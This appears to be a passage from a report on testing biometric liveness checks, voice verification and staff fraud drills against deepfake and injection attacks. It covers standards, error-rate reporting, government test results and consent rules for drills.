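Separate standards cover presentation attacks, which show an imitation to the sensor, and injection attacks. *Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC 30107-3, 2023) explains how to test a system against presentation attacks only. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), from the European standards committee CEN, covers injection and leaves presentation attacks to the ISO/IEC series. Passing the ISO/IEC test therefore provides no evidence about injected deepfakes, so a bank should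 ask a supplier for both results.

CEN approved the document provisionally, for three years at first, and planned to ask its members after two whether it should become a full European standard. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026) reports that the telecommunications standards body ETSI already requires independent injection tests under the CEN document for some European identity services.

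### Attacks accepted and customers rejected

Testers of a liveness check report two error rates:

attack acceptance rate = attacks accepted as genuine ÷ attacks presented

genuine rejection rate = genuine users rejected as attacks ÷ genuine users tested

Technical reports call these APCER and BPCER. Both are necessary because a system that rejected everybody would have an attack acceptance rate of zero. Most systems produce a score, and the owner chooses the threshold at which a face passes. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also turns away more customers.

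An average over all types of attack can hide a serious weakness. Suppose testers make 100 attempts with each of three types:

| Attack type | Attempts | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| C | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| All | 300 | 13 | 4.3% |

A criminal who learns what works will use type C every time and succeed in about 12% of attempts, so 12% is the figure to report. If the testers had made 1,000 attempts with type A and kept the others the same, the average would have fallen to 1.1% even though the system had not changed.

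ISO/IEC gives a more extreme example with ten types of attack. One system detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. Another detects 85% of each type. The first system is less secure despite its higher average, because anyone who discovers the tenth type can get in every time. The ranking reverses if the owner can prevent that type of attack in another way, such as by posting a guard beside the camera.

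The worst-case figure also has weaknesses. If 12 of 100 attempts succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 20%. A laboratory that tries twenty types of attack also tends to find a higher maximum than one that tries three, so a thorough test can make a product look worse than a superficial test would. ISO/IEC warns that testers with different skills and resources may get different rates even for the same type of attack.

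### Government tests of liveness checks

In early 2023, NIST compared 82 algorithms from 45 developers on roughly 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 genuine ones (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)*). The algorithms worked on stored images, mostly stills, so they could not prompt the user to move. NIST did not test injection attacks.

With thresholds set to reject 1% of genuine images, the best algorithm for each type of impersonation missed between 0% and 13% of attacks. Several algorithms caught every ordinary printed or on-screen photograph. For the hardest type, which NIST did not name, even the best algorithm had to reject 20% of genuine images to miss only 1% of attacks. Different algorithms led on different types, so no single product achieved all of these results. Adding together the scores of four good algorithms worked better than the best single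 algorithm on every type. The algorithms are almost four years old, but the large differences between types of attack remain a reason to test each type separately.

In 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security tested 21 liveness-check systems with 661 volunteers, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. Six systems were active, meaning that the user had to cooperate, for example by turning their head. The other 15 were passive and analysed existing images or video. The department looked at each system's worst result across phones and types of attack, and wanted both error rates below 3%.

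Two of the active systems caught every attack, but no active system met the limit for rejecting genuine users. The active systems rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine users, and most rejected older people significantly more often. Nine of the 15 passive systems met that limit, and two passive systems caught every attack. However, fewer passive systems met the security limit as the attacks became more sophisticated.

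The 2025 test of six active and 12 passive systems was also discouraging. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight passive systems met the limit for rejecting genuine users, but only one, from Paravision, met the limit for accepting attacks. It accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected under 0.5% of genuine users. Among the active systems, Idemia's met every limit, with rates of 3.3% and 4.8% respectively. Both rates exceed the 3% limits used in 2024, so the numbers of systems that passed in the two years aren't comparable.

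The company Aware said its passive system blocked every attack in class C, one of the test's three classes, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*. That may be true, but the system must have let through too many attacks of other kinds, because Paravision's was the only passive system within the overall limit. Buyers should ask for results from any class that a company's announcement leaves out.

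A criminal may not need to beat the liveness check if the document check is weaker. In the same programme, one document checker rejected over 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Loosening its threshold would let in more fakes, and tightening it would exclude nearly everyone.

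### Dark rooms and different phones

Customers take selfies at night and on whatever phone they own, and this changes the results. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine companies' passive systems on photographs of 634 volunteers, taken on three models of phone. The companies had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. The study counted how many systems stayed below 3% on all three phones, and used a statistical model to estimate the rejection rate of a typical system:

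| Conditions | Systems below 3% on every phone | Typical genuine rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding the user | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Office-level light, with an app taking the picture | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff guiding the user | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

One system rejected nobody in office light on any of the three phones tested. In low light, it rejected 66% of people photographed with an iPhone 14 and 4% of the same group photographed with a Galaxy S22. A bank that tested the system only in a bright office would not have found this problem.

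The study didn't measure how many attacks the systems accepted, but Howard and colleagues point out that an owner facing customer complaints may loosen the threshold, which lets in more attacks even in good light. Testers should therefore measure both rates at the threshold the bank uses, and repeat the test whenever that threshold changes.

### Early results on injection

There is less public evidence on injection attacks, and some of it comes from sellers. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* reports that the company's product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of independent testing under the CEN specification and rejected 1.3% of genuine users. Reporting both rates is good practice, but the strength of a perfect blocking rate as evidence depends on the number and variety of attempts, which readers can't infer from the length of the test.

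Rantahalvari and colleagues tested whether a phone's motion sensors could provide an extra warning, since a person taking a selfie moves the phone slightly. They recorded 375 genuine selfies by 30 people and 35 stand-ins for attacks. One method rejected 2.4% of genuine attempts and accepted 32% of the stand-ins. This method would be useless as the only check, but as an additional one it would have caught about two-thirds of the stand-ins while rejecting few genuine customers. The stand-ins were not real injection attacks, and everyone used the same model of phone, so the result may not carry over to a working service.

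### What NIST asks of identity services

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) set requirements for services that verify people for US government agencies. A service that collects face images remotely must accept fewer than 7% of impersonation attempts in a test that follows the ISO/IEC standard. Independent testers must periodically examine its systems under conditions close to real use, and the service must publish at least a summary of the results.

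The 7% limit applies to the whole biometric system, whereas a liveness test usually covers only one part of it. If 10% of imitations pass the liveness check and 60% of those also match the victim's portrait, the whole system accepts 6% of imitations, which is within the limit. A buyer can't directly compare that 6% with another company's liveness score, because the 6% also depends on portrait matching.

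A 7% chance per attempt is also generous to a criminal who can keep trying, since ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 52% of the time. To reduce this danger, NIST's volume on logging in limits failed attempts and allows a face or fingerprint only together with a physical item, such as the user's own phone or security key. A new applicant has no such item yet, so opening an account depends more heavily on the document and face checks.

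To counter injection, NIST requires technical controls that make it more likely that the images came from a real camera, and analysis of all submitted media for signs of forgery. Services must test that analysis on both forged and genuine media and tell client organisations, on request, how many forgeries it missed. NIST sets no maximum miss rate. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, published criteria in March 2026 for checking compliance with the volume on identity proofing.

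NIST requires staff who check applicants by video to be trained in the signs of manipulated media. They must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face. These requests are probably more useful than the training because people are poor at spotting fakes, though better face-swapping software could make the requests less effective.

### Whether to keep voice checks

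In its volume on logging in, NIST permits face recognition with a liveness check but says that comparison based on voice "SHALL NOT be used". The case for such a ban is strong, since voices are easy to clone and customers can't change their voice the way they can change a stolen password.

Banks have a reasonable case for keeping voice checks. Some customers can use only the telephone, and the usual alternative is to ask questions about birthdays and addresses, whose answers criminals can buy or look up. A voice check requires no effort from the caller and can still catch an impostor who speaks in his own voice.

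How much that is worth depends on whether criminals switch to cloned voices. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 fraudulent calls, 900 in the criminal's own voice and 100 in a clone of the customer's. If the voice check stops 95% of the natural voices and 30% of the clones, it stops 885 calls. If all the criminals then switch to clones, it stops only 300 of 1,000. An average over both groups would have predicted 88.5%, so the bank should report the result for clones separately, as it would for the worst type of attack on a face check.

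The best compromise is to use a voice check only to raise suspicion. A mismatched voice could prompt the bank to call the customer back, but a matching voice would not excuse the caller from any other check. Rantahalvari and colleagues propose the same rule for phone motion, where a poor score can lead to further checks but a good one can't overrule a failed face match. For banks, the rule keeps most of the benefit they claim for voice checks, and a cloned voice would not get an attacker past the other checks. But genuine customers would no longer get through faster by speaking, which is the convenience that made voice checks attractive. A bank that won't give up that convenience is using voice as proof of identity, and should drop voice checks.

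To test the arrangement, the bank needs calls over ordinary phone lines from genuine customers, from strangers speaking naturally and from voice clones of consenting volunteers. Some of the genuine customers should have colds or be calling from a noisy street. The bank should measure whether each caller gained access to the account, since an attacker who passes the voice check with a clone but fails the call-back still can't get in.

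### Drills for payment staff and help desks

A company can test its staff in the same way by sending them false requests. Payment staff might get an urgent request to transfer money to a new supplier, and a help desk might get a request to reset the password of an employee who has supposedly lost a phone. The company decides beforehand what the procedure requires, such as a call back on a number already on file, approval by a second person or a delay before the change takes effect. The drill then tests whether staff would have sent the money or reset the password before those steps were complete.

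Whether the employee recognised a fake is a secondary matter. Suppose 100 drill calls produce these invented results:

| | Procedure held | Procedure broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee suspected a fake | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| Employee suspected nothing | 59 | 11 | 70 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Only 30 employees were suspicious, but the procedure stopped 85 of the calls. If a listening course doubled the number of suspicious employees and changed nothing else, about 14 calls would succeed instead of 15. It would help far more if the payment software held the money until somebody had recorded a call-back.

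Testers should record separately any employee who refuses a payment request only because the voice sounded odd. A better voice clone might have succeeded, so the refusal is weak evidence that the procedure works.

The two error rates apply here too, so the company should include genuine requests and record how many staff refuse them or delay them unreasonably. It should report each scenario separately, because a team that handles fake suppliers well may give in to a fake chief executive. Some drills should contact both the person who asks for a payment and the person who approves it, since the Fideuram fraudsters had prepared both.

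Most drills don't need a cloned voice, because an unfamiliar human caller tests the call-back rule just as well and raises fewer ethical problems. A clone is justified when the company wants to know whether a familiar voice makes staff skip steps. It could then randomly assign employees to hear the same script in either a clone of their director's voice or an ordinary voice. That comparison would help fill a gap left by the phishing and phone experiments.

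### Consent and limits

The person whose voice the company clones should agree in writing to the specific scripts, listeners and dates, and be able to withdraw. A junior employee may find it hard to refuse an employer, so a senior director is a better choice. The testers should restrict access to the recordings and the cloned voice and delete both when the drill ends, because criminals could use a leaked clone to impersonate that person.

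Employees can't consent to each test call without spoiling the test, but the company can tell them that drills will take place during the year and what it will record. Advance notice probably makes staff more careful, as a warning did in the phone experiment with volunteer secretaries. That is acceptable if the company gives the same notice all the time, since real fraudsters will then face equally careful staff.

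Scripts for test calls should stick to routine subjects such as invoices and lost phones. A false story about an injured child or a threatened dismissal might be realistic, but it could do harm and would teach the company little about its payment rules. The caller should stop if the employee becomes distressed, if someone outside the company gets involved or if a real payment or account could be affected. A manager who knows about the drill should be reachable throughout, so that nobody reports the test to the police. The testers should explain the drill to the employee the same day.

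Results should go to managers as team rates, without names, and should not be used for discipline. Employees who fear punishment may hide a real mistake, and a bank has the best chance of recovering a payment in the first hours after it is sent.

### How long training lasts

NIST requires identity services to reassess their face-comparison staff every year and retrain those who need it. This requirement doesn't show that the training stays effective for a year. The experiment with volunteer secretaries doesn't show it either, because the volunteers had only just been warned.

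A company can measure how quickly training fades by training everyone at once and then drilling a different group after one, six and twelve months. Drilling the same people each time would give misleading results, because each drill also retrains them. If staff followed the procedure in 90% of calls after one month and 70% after six, the company would have good reason to retrain more often than once a year. With 100 calls in each group, the margin of error on the 70% would be about nine percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 85% could easily be chance. Small firms will rarely have enough staff to detect a decline of that size, and would do better to build the call-back into their payment software so that it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.
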